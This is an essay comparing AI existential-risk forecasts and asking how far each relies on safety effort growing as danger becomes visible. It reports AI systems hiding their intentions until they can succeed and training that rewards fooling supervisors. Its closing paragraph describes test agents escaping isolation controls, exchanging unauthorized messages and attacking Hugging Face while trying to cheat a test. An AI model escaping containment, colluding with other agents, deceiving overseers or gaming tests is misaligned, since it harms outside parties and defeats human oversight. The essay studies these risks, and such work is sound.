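# Do optimistic AI risk forecasts assume that alignment effort will grow with the danger?

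## What the assumption says and where it enters a forecast

Forecasts of the danger from advanced artificial intelligence usually give a probability that AI systems will cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale. That probability depends on how dangerous the technology is and on how much people will do about the danger before it arrives, and a forecaster has to guess at both. Many forecasters who give low or moderate probabilities expect safety research to gain people and money as AI systems improve and their dangers become easier to see. Responsive effort is a short name for this expectation.

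Rohin Shah's 2019 estimate of AI risk includes the expectation that alignment effort will grow with the danger. Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley; he now heads the alignment and safety team for artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Asya Bergal of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, asked him how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He first answered 80 to 90%, then settled on 90% even though he said it felt far too confident. About five months later, he restated the estimate in his newsletter as a roughly 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe (extinction, or some other permanent loss of humanity's future) "without additional intervention by longtermists".

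Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and some of them work on AI risk for that reason. Shah's condition excludes their further work but keeps everyone else's, above all that of the machine-learning researchers he expected to notice problems as they came up and fix them. So his 90% estimate includes the expected effect of a good deal of safety work that nobody had yet done when he gave it.

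### What the number is a probability of

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Capability means the range and difficulty of the tasks the system can do. Some researchers define alignment more broadly. Shah's newsletter contrasts the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that is much more pessimistic. Christiano sees the task as building an AI that tries to do what you want. MIRI also wants the system to do well when it builds its own successors, and it once defined an aligned system as one that produces good outcomes when someone runs it. A forecaster who uses that older definition will count some disasters as alignment failures that Christiano would attribute to other causes.

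Safety effort is all the people, money, computing power and labour of AI systems that go into making AI safe. It includes alignment research, testing models for dangerous abilities, and monitoring them once they are in use.

A probability of AI catastrophe also needs a stated event, and the event behind Shah's figure was worded in different ways. Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019) reported a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe". The summary above the transcript makes the narrower claim that AI systems will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", meaning pursuing goals that bring them into conflict with people. A reader complained under Bergal's post that these are different claims. Shah agreed that the extinction wording was the best, and confirmed that he had considered only misaligned AI, not misuse by people or effects such as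 a higher risk of nuclear war. He also advised against taking the number too seriously, since on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

### Three baselines

Even with the event fixed, the figure depends on what the forecaster assumes about future work.

A frozen-effort forecast holds safety effort at its present level while capability keeps rising. Hardly anyone expects this to happen, but the forecast is useful because it estimates how large the problem would be if nobody did more about it, which is the natural figure to cite when asking people to do more. The forecaster must still choose whether to hold constant the number of safety researchers or their proportion of the field, since the two would differ greatly after ten years of growth.

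Shah's 90% belongs to another kind of forecast, in which one group is absent and everyone else carries on and reacts. Members of the group have a good reason to ask for such a forecast, because they want to know what difference they make. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, also from August 2019, Bergal put a more carefully worded question of this kind to Gleave, another PhD student at the Berkeley centre, asking him to imagine a world in which the effective altruism movement was not pushing for AI safety and no separate safety movement existed outside the AI research community.

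The two questions exclude different amounts of work. Ruling out "additional" intervention still counts whatever longtermists had done by 2019, while Gleave had to imagine that the whole movement did not exist. In the comments under Bergal's post, Shah used a third wording, "no action from longtermists". It is also unclear who belongs to the group. In 2019 Shah was a prominent member of the effective altruism community, and he now runs a safety team inside one of the largest AI developers. Anyone who repeated his estimate today would have to decide whether to treat that team as longtermists, whose work is excluded, or as part of an AI company doing what AI companies do by default.

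An all-things-considered forecast avoids the difficulty because it is a best guess at what will happen, including how the forecaster expects everybody to respond. Shah reported that the philosopher Toby Ord prefers this form because it is usually unclear exactly what a conditional forecast is conditional on.

A forecaster with one set of beliefs can give three different risk figures, depending on what the question assumes about safety effort. Suppose she thinks that today's effort, held constant, would leave a 30% chance of catastrophe. She expects companies and universities to respond and remove two thirds of that risk, which leaves 10%. She expects longtermists to halve the remainder, which leaves 5%. She can truthfully answer 30%, 10% or 5%, so an accurate quote could make her seem either a pessimist or an optimist. The last step follows one that Shah took. In a comment on Bergal's post,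 he went from 1 in 10 without longtermists to 1 in 20 with them by assuming that their work halves the risk, and he called the result "very made up". He gave no figure for the earlier step, from constant effort to 1 in 10.

That missing step is where responsive effort enters. Write F for the frozen-effort risk, a for the fraction of it that everyone outside the group will remove, and g for the fraction of the remainder that the group will remove. Then:

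- risk with the group left out = F × (1 − a)
- all-things-considered risk = F × (1 − a) × (1 − g)

Shah's answer fixes only the product F × (1 − a), at about 10%. F is 10% if a is zero, 20% if a is one half, and 50% if a is four fifths. Someone who finds the problem fairly easy and expects no extra work from the wider field therefore gives the same answer as someone who thinks present effort leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe but trusts the field to remove most of that risk. The two would disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy, but a reader could not learn this from the published number.

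The formula simplifies by treating the two groups' work as separate cuts to the risk. Gleave thought a few safety researchers could have great influence precisely by getting the rest of the AI research community to pay more attention. If he is right, removing the safety researchers also lowers *a*.

Gleave's estimates show how much a forecast can depend on the amount of safety work it assumes. He put the chance that advanced AI, once built, "poses a significant risk of harm" at 60 to 70% without the safety movement. He thought it might fall to 30 to 40% if the safety community kept growing at its current pace, and to 10 or 20% in the best case. These figures aren't comparable to Shah's 10%, because a significant risk of harm is a much weaker condition than extinction. Earlier in the same conversation, Gleave had also said he was reasonably optimistic that things would work out even with no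 safety community. Still, he was forecasting the same technology each time, and his estimate roughly halved when he assumed that the safety community would keep growing.

A forecast can also fall without anyone acting to reduce the risk. In Ord's example of climate change, policy reduced the risk by lowering emissions below what they would otherwise have been, whereas evidence that temperatures respond less to emissions than scientists had feared showed that the risk had been lower all along. In the notation above, such discoveries change F, while responsive effort works through a and g. A low figure for AI risk therefore doesn't prove that its author relies on responsive effort, because F may be small to begin with. Gleave, for example, gave a 20 to 30% probability that safety would more or less take care of itself unless developers were completely careless.

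### What has to grow

"Safety effort will grow" can mean at least three things, and people often slide from one to another.

The assumption can mean that the absolute amount of effort will grow, with more researchers, more money and more computing power. Gleave described a feeling of this kind among AI researchers, who thought it was too early to work on safety because hundreds of times as many people would naturally be doing so nearer the time. Others mean that the safety share will grow, which is the fraction of a developer's or a field's resources that goes to safety. Or the claim may be that effort will grow as fast as the work needed to make the newest systems safe.

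Suppose a field has 1,000 AI researchers, 20 of them working on safety, and some years later has 10,000, with 100 on safety. Safety effort has grown fivefold, while its share of researchers has dropped from 2% to 1%. If the newer systems take three times as much work to make safe, the field is better placed than it was, even though the share has fallen. If 300 of the 10,000 worked on safety instead, effort would have grown fifteenfold and the share would have risen to 3%, but the field would still have fallen well behind if the newer systems took forty times as much work to make safe.

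Only keeping pace with the problem bears directly on risk. A catastrophe depends on whether the safety work done by a certain date is enough for the systems that exist then, and we can't judge that from a headcount or a percentage without some idea of how hard the problem has become. The percentage is informative only if the difficulty of making AI safe rises in step with the total amount of work on AI, which would need its own argument. In that case, keeping pace requires a constant share of the work to go to safety.

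Safety work can also keep pace with the danger without more effort, because better tools can raise the safety yield, the amount of useful safety knowledge a given effort produces in a given time. Robert Long, who interviewed Gleave with Bergal, asked him to distinguish between two possibilities, that safety problems might get easier as advanced AI comes closer and that more people might work on them. Gleave attributed 15 to 20% of his overall optimism to growing attention and about 5% to easier problems. Strictly speaking, only growing attention is responsive effort, but a risk forecast needs a view on both.

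### What sets the growth off

Greater capability can increase safety effort even if nobody is alarmed. Better systems bring in more users and revenue, which lets a company hire more safety staff. Better systems also turn safety problems into product problems. Gleave gives the example of a researcher who cannot get a robot to do what she wants, so she develops a new way for it to learn by imitation. He thought that people who had never heard of AI safety were doing the vast majority of relevant research this way.

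The other trigger is urgency. People see a danger after an accident, a failed test or a convincing argument, and they move money and careers towards reducing it. Gleave expected a huge amount of attention once the issues became obvious, and said a major catastrophe involving AI would both raise his estimate of the technical risk and draw in more effort. Shah also relies on urgency. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he still expected people to see many of the problems in advance and act on them.

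The two triggers, urgency and capability, can occur separately. A profitable system that passes every test brings in money without worrying anyone, and the safety work it funds will tend to be work that customers notice. A bad accident with a modest system causes alarm but brings no new revenue or better tools. A forecaster who relies on urgency therefore has to argue that the danger will become visible while there is still time to act. One who relies on capability doesn't need visible danger, but has to argue that the research that makes a product reliable is roughly the research that prevents a catastrophe.

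AI labour is the part of safety effort most closely tied to capability. Safety researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and reading results, and an AI system that does some of this adds to the work much as another colleague would. AI-assisted alignment is the use of AI systems to do or speed up the research that makes later AI systems safe. Shah suggested something like this in 2019, when he proposed working out how to handle systems ten times as intelligent as people and then asking those systems for help with whatever came next. This labour grows as models improve, and a developer can get more of it by adding computing power instead of waiting for new researchers to be trained. The same models can also speed up the research that makes AI more capable, so safety work may not keep pace even if AI labour rises greatly.

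## Forecasts that count on safety work growing

### The 2019 interviews

For its 2019 interviews, AI Impacts chose people who were fairly optimistic about AI safety, so their answers aren't representative of AI researchers in general. But the interviewers asked for reasons as well as numbers, and the reasons overlap. Shah summarised four of the conversations, including his own, in his newsletter. All four researchers doubted the traditional arguments for AI risk, thought sudden jumps in AI progress unlikely, thought the problem would be easier to solve once people knew more about it, and expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to try to solve it as the evidence came in. Only the last of these reasons depends on responsive effort, and someone could reject it and still be fairly optimistic because of the others.

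Shah's 90% estimate relies heavily on safety work growing in response to problems. His main reason for the estimate is that he expects gradual takeoff, meaning AI progress without sudden jumps, so that AI systems fail in lesser ways before any could cause extinction, and he expects researchers to learn from these failures. A more cynical observer would expect them to patch the symptom and release the system again, and Shah told AI Impacts that several people would dispute his view that researchers will learn. His evidence was that much research on fairness followed once someone noticed AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept deploying the systems during that time, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports the claim that researchers respond to visible problems, but it is weaker evidence that they will solve them, or that companies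 would hold back a system whose failures were more dangerous.

Shah gave a second figure that shows how much depends on having time to respond. Suppose the best AI system is below human level, and a week later there is one far smarter than any human. In that world he put the chance of doom at 70%, perhaps more, though he trusted this number even less than his others. The two figures together limit how likely he can have thought such a jump. If p is the probability of a jump and r is the risk without one, then:

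- 0.7 × p + r × (1 − p) = 0.1

Even if r is zero, p can't exceed one seventh, or about 14%. Since r can't exceed 10%, a jump would make the danger at least seven times as great.

Responsive effort accounts for only part of that difference. Shah also expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they came to use human concepts, and developers to avoid reckless racing because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He wrote in his newsletter that these arguments are also quite weak if progress is discontinuous. He added that most of his optimism came from believing that machine-learning researchers won't ignore the warning signs and that the arguments for AI risk are not watertight. In the notation of the previous section, heeded warnings raise *a*, the share of the risk that the wider world removes, while doubts about the arguments lower F, the risk at constant effort.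 He didn't say how much each contributed.

By December 2025 Shah was starting with the weakness of the arguments, telling 80,000 Hours that he knew of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. One common argument is that training might accidentally reward an AI system for deceiving people, and so teach it to seek power. Shah replied that developers will train systems on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month, not a year. A system trained this way should learn to get as much reward as it can within that time, and taking over the world would be useful to it only if it had much longer-term goals.

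He still expected people to see many problems in advance, but he cautioned that an AI system might behave well until it is strong enough to succeed at something worse. Methods that researchers develop on weaker systems must therefore keep working on stronger ones. He was little reassured by the good behaviour of today's models, because they don't yet produce the superhuman arguments that had worried him.

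Over six years, changes in Shah's career also gave him a closer view of how a company responds to safety problems. In the highlights Wiblin published, Shah says Google DeepMind cares about safety but can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Its Gemini models have to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage speed or some other property. A developer may therefore know how to fix a problem and still take a long time to do it. Shah nonetheless expects technical safety research largely to keep pace even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, provided developers devote the computing power to safety.

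Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2019, estimated in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation, though he called the figure "kind of a random number". It looks like Shah's number but measures something else. A 10% chance of losing everything of value would produce that expected loss, as would a 20% chance of losing half. Christiano counted only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't even trying to, which leaves out most of what people normally worry about with AI.

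He thought concerted effort might reduce the loss from 10% to 5%, where concerted effort meant something like a thousand people working full time for 20 years with a good theoretical understanding of the problem. One more person might then contribute a thousandth of that reduction, or 1 part in 20,000 of the future's expected value, which he considered a good use of a career. He was not predicting that anyone would do this extra work. But his 10% estimate already assumes some response, because several of the reasons behind it are things he expected other people to do.

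Christiano called these reasons "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that can rescue a character from disaster. There may be no real problem. If there is one, people may cope with it just by trying, or researchers may solve it on paper in advance. Failing that, people may decline to build AI systems that would destroy what they value. He also thought an unaligned AI might not be so bad, but gave that possibility little weight. The throws aren't independent, because an incompetent society is more likely to fail both at the research and at holding back from building dangerous systems. But strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

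Some of Christiano's other numbers can be used to estimate how much of the risk the response must remove. He put the odds that a non-trivial problem exists at about two to one, and the chance of a complete solution on paper at a third or more. If these are independent, the chance of a solution is exactly a third, and an unsolved problem would mean losing the whole future, then the expected loss is 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%. To get from 44% to 10%, other ways of avoiding the loss must remove more than three quarters of the risk, and most of that reduction must come from people coping as they go or refusing to build the system. Coping is responsive effort, while refusal is restraint, though people might also refuse because they have seen the danger. Christiano warned that he would give different numbers if asked a second time, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

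Part of his optimism does not depend on anyone responding to the danger. He reasoned that few things can each reduce the value of the future by 10%, since a hundred of them would leave almost nothing (0.9 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.00003). A reader of Shah's newsletter objected that the future might face several large dangers. If each removed 90% of the remaining value, the total would fall from 100 to 10, then to 1, then to 0.1. The starting assumption that large risks are rare therefore depends on assuming that humanity's prospects are good.

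Christiano also told AI Impacts that to be nearly as pessimistic as MIRI, he would have to believe both that the problem was insolubly hard and that the evidence for this would never get better than it was in 2019. If the evidence improved, he expected more people to accept that trial and error would fail, and to act on it. So even if the problem was insoluble, he was counting on the danger becoming easier to demonstrate.

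His later figures are much higher, although they measure different events. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed him at 10 to 20%. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* gives a fuller set of his estimates, including a 22% probability of AI takeover and a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, 9% for extinction by other routes such as more destructive wars, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. Only the takeover figure measures something similar to what he estimated in 2019.

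In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* quotes him as saying that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. In November he put the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* by the blogger thezvi. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year unless development slowed. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI*, a Bulgarian report on lectures he gave that month, says he thought the risk would stay extremely high even if governments took realistic measures.

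The 50% figure assumes haste, so it isn't a revision of the 10%. His opinion of the response has clearly changed, though. In 2019 he thought better evidence would move people to act. In the interview that thezvi quotes, he says that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately. He also says that his most obvious forecasting error was underestimating the speed of progress, which matters because faster progress gives people less time to react.

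Gleave concluded that early researchers should lay foundations for later ones instead of trying to solve everything themselves. He reasoned that hundreds of times more people might be working on safety nearer the time, and that they would understand the danger better.

Gleave didn't expect the additional safety researchers to arrive early. He thought the AI research community had become too interested in flashy results, and doubted that it would focus on reliable systems until it came under strong commercial or outside pressure. He said self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but that their risks were very obvious. According to Shah's summary, Gleave would worry less if AI researchers began working on the relevant problems voluntarily, and more if developers fell into an arms race. He also gave about a 10% chance that a caricature of MIRI's position is right, and any design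 not based on mathematical principles will be unsafe. In that case, even hundreds of times more people using ordinary methods would not be enough.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a recommendation that depends on later effort more than any of these estimates do. He thought perhaps a hundred people should attend to AI risk for now, and that society should save other resources until the problem became clear or researchers had a concrete design to work on. Hanson expected human-level AI to take centuries and to arrive through many small advances. He reasoned that if AI could arrive all at once, and the average wait was two centuries, there would be a half-percent chance of its arriving next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. But if progress is smooth, he argued, the arrival date is more predictable and people can safely wait.

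Like the others, Hanson had reasons for optimism that don't depend on anyone responding to the danger. Economists study principal–agent problems, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has interests of its own. Hanson argued that the principal's losses tend to be bounded even when the agent is much smarter. Shah agreed with almost everything else Hanson said but found this claim about perfectly rational agents "crazy".

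Hanson also described how early concern could reduce the later response. In his account, researchers may hold careful views, but AI safety has thousands of enthusiasts who confidently predict doom, and if doom fails to arrive the public will learn to ignore the subject. His advice to wait therefore assumes that people will still listen when the time comes, and also that they will recognise it. If Christiano's one in three is anywhere near right, researchers already have the concrete designs that Hanson wanted them to wait for, and the resources saved by waiting should now be going into safety work.

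### Ord and Karnofsky

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also gave a figure of 1 in 10, for the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His estimates allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow. He wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual, with concern and resources staying at their present levels, but he thought such figures would mislead readers by overstating the chance of catastrophe.

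Ord's 1 in 10 is therefore an all-things-considered forecast, and his frozen-effort figure must be well above it. The size of the gap depends on what "substantially" means. The frozen-effort figure is 15% if he expected the response to remove a third of the risk, and 30% if he expected it to remove two thirds.

Ord's forecast is also less optimistic than it looks beside Shah's. In a 2020 podcast interview, Ord gave about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Shah set no deadline, and he put the risk at about 5% after including the work of longtermists. So if people do build such systems, Ord's estimate of the risk is about four times Shah's, even though both men allow for the response they expect. Some of the gap arises because Ord also counts futures in which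 people survive but have permanently lost control.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a forecast that excluded much of the response to the danger. He assumed that the communities and research fields devoted to existential risk from misaligned AI would grow no further in size or influence and would produce no very surprising insights. He still saw a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, an outcome he called "success without dignity".

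Karnofsky and Shah both considered what would happen without additional specialist effort. Shah gave the world a 90% chance of being fine, and Karnofsky gave it better than 10%. Karnofsky's figure is only a lower bound, so their views may be closer than they sound. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that the situation wasn't hopeless, and didn't need to say how much better than 10% the odds were. Astral Codex Ten put him at 50% on what it called a "somewhat related question".

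Karnofsky's account of how things could go well has two stages. In the first, someone builds AI systems of roughly human ability that do what their developers intend. He thought this might prove trivial or extremely hard, depending partly on how often training rewards a system for fooling its supervisors. Companies would have ordinary business reasons to make such rewards rare, and might test their models aggressively just to avoid lawsuits. In the second stage, people have to prevent anyone from deploying stronger and less safe systems. They could use the safe systems for alignment research, and Karnofsky didn't think this research had to keep up with capability for long. One cheap method that works on systems of any strength, or one decisive demonstration of danger, might be enough.

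So Karnofsky assumes that the specialist field won't grow but that companies and AI labour will respond to the danger. His forecast is closer than Shah's to one that holds safety effort fixed, because it doesn't depend on researchers being conscientious or institutions acting wisely. He expected society's handling of AI risk to look like "a dumpster fire" but thought people might come through anyway, much as they have with other global threats.

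He named three main objections. AI systems might pass human level so quickly that nobody has time to use the safe ones. It might be very hard to build human-level systems that don't have ambitious goals of their own. A few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even when safe ones greatly outnumber them. He considered each objection less than 50% likely. If the three were independent and each 40% likely, there would be about a 22% chance that none of them holds, so a person could think each objection unlikely and still expect disaster.

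One of the conditions Karnofsky found encouraging has since weakened. In 2023 the most capable models were trained mainly to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which a system is rewarded for good results. He guessed that developers would rely more on rewarding the outcomes of long tasks, which he thought made deception more likely. According to Wiblin's summary of the Shah interview, by December 2025 developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks lasting up to a week.

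### Forecasting panels

The estimates so far come from people who work on AI risk or have written about it at length. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has put similar questions to larger and more varied groups. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and most of the others specialized in particular risks. Participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts.

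The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for experts.

Participants weren't asked to hold safety effort constant in either question, so their forecasts account for everything they expected to happen, including any response to the danger. The medians don't show how much of a response they expected. A participant who gave 0.38% may believe that AI will still be too weak to kill everyone in 2100, that alignment is easy, or that companies and governments will act in time.

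In 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). After weeks of reading and discussion, the groups' forecasts had changed little. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

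The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon and how abruptly AI would change the world. A slower timetable leaves more time for safety work, but it would lower a forecast for this century even if nobody did any.

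One of the most important near-term questions for both groups was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find AI systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would be evidence that the technology is dangerous, which raises F. It would also alarm people and bring in more safety work, which raises *a*. A forecaster who says the finding would not change her estimate may think it unimportant or may expect the two effects to cancel out, so responsive effort is hard to isolate in a panel's answers.

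### How far each forecast depends on the response

The table ranks the forecasts by how much they would change if safety effort stopped responding to capability and danger. It omits the panel medians because they give no way to tell how much they would change.

| Forecast | What the forecaster said | Dependence on responsive effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2019 | About a hundred people on the problem for now | Very high: waiting is sensible only if others do the work later |
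| Shah, 2019 | 10% risk of extinction without more work by longtermists | High: he relies on researchers heeding warnings and fixing the causes |
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 10 within a century | High: business as usual would make it "substantially" higher |
| Christiano, 2019 | 10% of the future's expected value lost | Fairly high: coping along the way is one of several saving throws |
| Gleave, 2019 | 30 to 40% chance of significant harm if the safety community keeps growing | Moderate: growth roughly halves the risk, but he has other reasons for optimism |
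| Karnofsky, 2023 | Better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover | Low for specialists, higher for companies and AI labour |
| Christiano, 2026 | 50% chance of disaster at full speed | Low: he assumes that developers don't slow down for safety |

Hanson's place at the top and Christiano's 2026 figure at the bottom are fairly certain. Ordering Shah and Ord takes judgement, because neither published a figure for constant effort. Ord said outright that his number would rise in that case, while Shah, in his stated reasons, put more weight on what researchers will do. Gleave could reasonably rank higher, since his estimate of harm fell each time he assumed more safety work. He ranks below Christiano because he attributed only 15 to 20% of his overall optimism to growing attention.

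## Why effort might rise as danger becomes visible

It isn't enough for a forecaster who counts on responsive effort to say that people dislike disasters. The forecaster also has to explain how a danger that exists mostly in argument turns into research that somebody pays for and finishes. The explanation that Shah and the other interviewed optimists give, in outline, has four premises:

1. AI systems fail in ways that people survive before they fail in ways that people don't.
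2. The people who direct research recognise these failures as signs of the larger problem.
3. They have reason to fix the cause and not just patch the symptom.
4. People and money can move in time.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so small doubts compound, as they did with Karnofsky's three objections. If each premise has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, all four hold with a probability of about 41%. At 90% each, the probability is about 66%. These figures understate the argument's strength, because a premise can hold in part. Developers who recognise half the failures and fix half of those still remove some risk. But the compounding explains how two people who differ only slightly on each premise can disagree widely about *a*, the share of the risk that the wider world removes.

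### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters may generally underrate how people will respond to danger. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) argued that people too often assume others will sleepwalk into a disaster. One of his examples was Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to do what was needed to avoid a bloody revolution. The others were predictions of environmental disaster, resource depletion, and chaos from the year-2000 computer bug. Schubert thought that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe was possible, but determined and ingenious people prevented it.

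He suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. Forecasters also blur predictions (what they would bet on) with warnings (what they expect if nobody acts), so they let a forecast that assumes constant effort pass for one that takes everything into account.

Some people may have good reason to blur the difference between warning of what will happen if nobody acts and predicting disaster unconditionally. The warning is easy to ignore because everybody knows that somebody will act. An unconditional prediction alarms people more, and may defeat itself by getting them to act. Schubert added that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves too. That could happen with AI risk, since people who expect others to deal with it may do less themselves.

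Readers replied with examples of disasters that people had failed to avert. Diplomats had more than a month to settle the crisis that led to the First World War. Hitler's generals did not stop him from invading the Soviet Union while Germany was still fighting Britain. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, but many lifeboats left partly empty. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders could tell themselves that the monetary authorities had learned to prevent recessions.

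Schubert replied that he had never claimed sleepwalking doesn't happen, only that people overestimate how often it does. He also rejected a stronger claim, which one reader quoted from the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always avoids slow-moving disasters it can see coming. He saw sleepwalk bias as one of several considerations, and thought others might outweigh it and leave people too optimistic about existential risk overall. He also allowed that specialists in such risks might already have overcorrected for the bias.

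Prompted by the replies, he listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may come too fast or be hard to observe. People may see it but care more about nearer problems. Conflict or free-riding may stop them from cooperating, or the problem may be technically harder than they first thought. He suggested that the danger from advanced AI might be hard to observe.

### The year-2000 fault and pandemic preparedness

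The year-2000 fault is the best of Schubert's examples to quantify. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In late 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem between 1995 and 2001. US output over those seven years was roughly $64 trillion, so the estimate came to about one dollar in every 640. Effort also grew as the date approached. When the White House budget office first added up federal agencies' plans in early 1997, it expected them to spend $2.3 billion. By late 1999 it expected them to spend more than $8 billion.

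Few serious failures followed. That fits Schubert's account, but Italy and Russia had prepared much less and also had little trouble, which critics took as a sign that much of the American spending was unnecessary. Defenders replied that such countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software makers had already paid for. The case is good evidence that people will spend heavily on a danger they foresee, but it doesn't show how much of the risk the spending removed, because either a small F or a large *a* would have led to few failures.

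By contrast, effort on pandemic preparedness in the United States rose after visible threats and then fell, though nobody had shown that the danger was smaller than it had seemed. The anthrax letters of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003 brought new money into public health. Grants from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to help states and cities prepare for health emergencies then fell from over $900 million a year in the early 2000s to under $700 million by 2019, before adjusting for inflation. Officials also handed out much of the national stockpile of protective masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced them when Covid-19 arrived.

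Effort can rise with the latest alarm even when the underlying danger hasn't changed. For AI, this matters most if warnings are rare, because the response to one may fade before the next arrives. Attention has less time to fade if developers release new systems every few months and some fail in new ways.

The two cases differ on nearly all of Schubert's conditions, and AI resembles the pandemic case more closely:

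| What makes sleepwalking likelier | Year-2000 fault | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster comes too fast | No: everyone knew the date | Yes, once an outbreak spreads | Depends on the speed of progress |
| Danger is hard to observe | No: a tester could set the clock forward | Partly: past outbreaks are a guide | Partly: systems may hide their failures |
| Nearer problems seem more urgent | Less and less as the date approached | Yes, between outbreaks | Possibly, between incidents |
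| Conflict or free-riding | Little: owners paid for their own failures | Some: every country gains from others' work | Yes: developers compete |
| Problem is harder than expected | No: the work was mostly tedious | Varies with the disease | Unknown |

### How the choice of cases biases the answer

One of Schubert's readers pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which is hard to collect. The choice of sample can change the result a lot. Suppose experts warn of 100 dangers. Forty would have come to nothing anyway, people avert another 40, and 20 become disasters. People have averted 40 of the 60 real dangers, or two thirds. Crediting human effort for all 80 failed predictions would give a success rate of 80%, while studying only famous disasters would give a rate of zero.

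Other gaps bias the record in both directions. It omits successes in which engineers dealt with a danger so early that nobody made a public prediction about it. It also could not include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. The fact that at least some people survived every past danger is therefore no evidence about dangers that nobody would survive.

Shah told AI Impacts that historical case studies could change his mind about how AI researchers will handle problems. A handful of memorable cases should change his view only a little, because writers on either side can easily pick cases that support their argument. Cases that share AI's main features would be more useful, which is one reason to look at how AI developers have handled their own failures.

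### Whether survivable failures come first

Weak AI systems tend to do less damage than strong ones when they go wrong, but people can learn from those smaller failures only if AI improves gradually. Shah feared a sudden jump, which would give nobody a chance to see how intermediate systems fail. In the interview, he imagined a gradual takeoff in which AI became twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four, and he stressed that this need not be slow in calendar time.

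Gradual progress produces early failures, but people still have to notice them. Bergal objected that a system might go wrong in ways its developers don't recognise, and that they would then release a bigger version with the same defect. Shah agreed that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, because people who saw what a hostile system was doing would switch it off. But he would be very surprised if people hadn't already caught an earlier system deceiving them, in a case they survived. Developers who found a system hiding information would investigate why. He conceded that he had no particular argument that a system couldn't hide its intentions successfully.

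The disagreement is about whether some AI systems will try to deceive people before they are good at it. Those that do will sometimes get caught. A system that judges its own abilities well can wait until it expects to succeed, and until then its record will look like that of an honest system. Good behaviour therefore can't settle the disagreement, but a failed deception shows that the problem is real and that people can detect at least some cases of it.

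In July 2026 OpenAI had a failure of roughly the kind Shah expected. It was testing how well its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. Many of the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face survived, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

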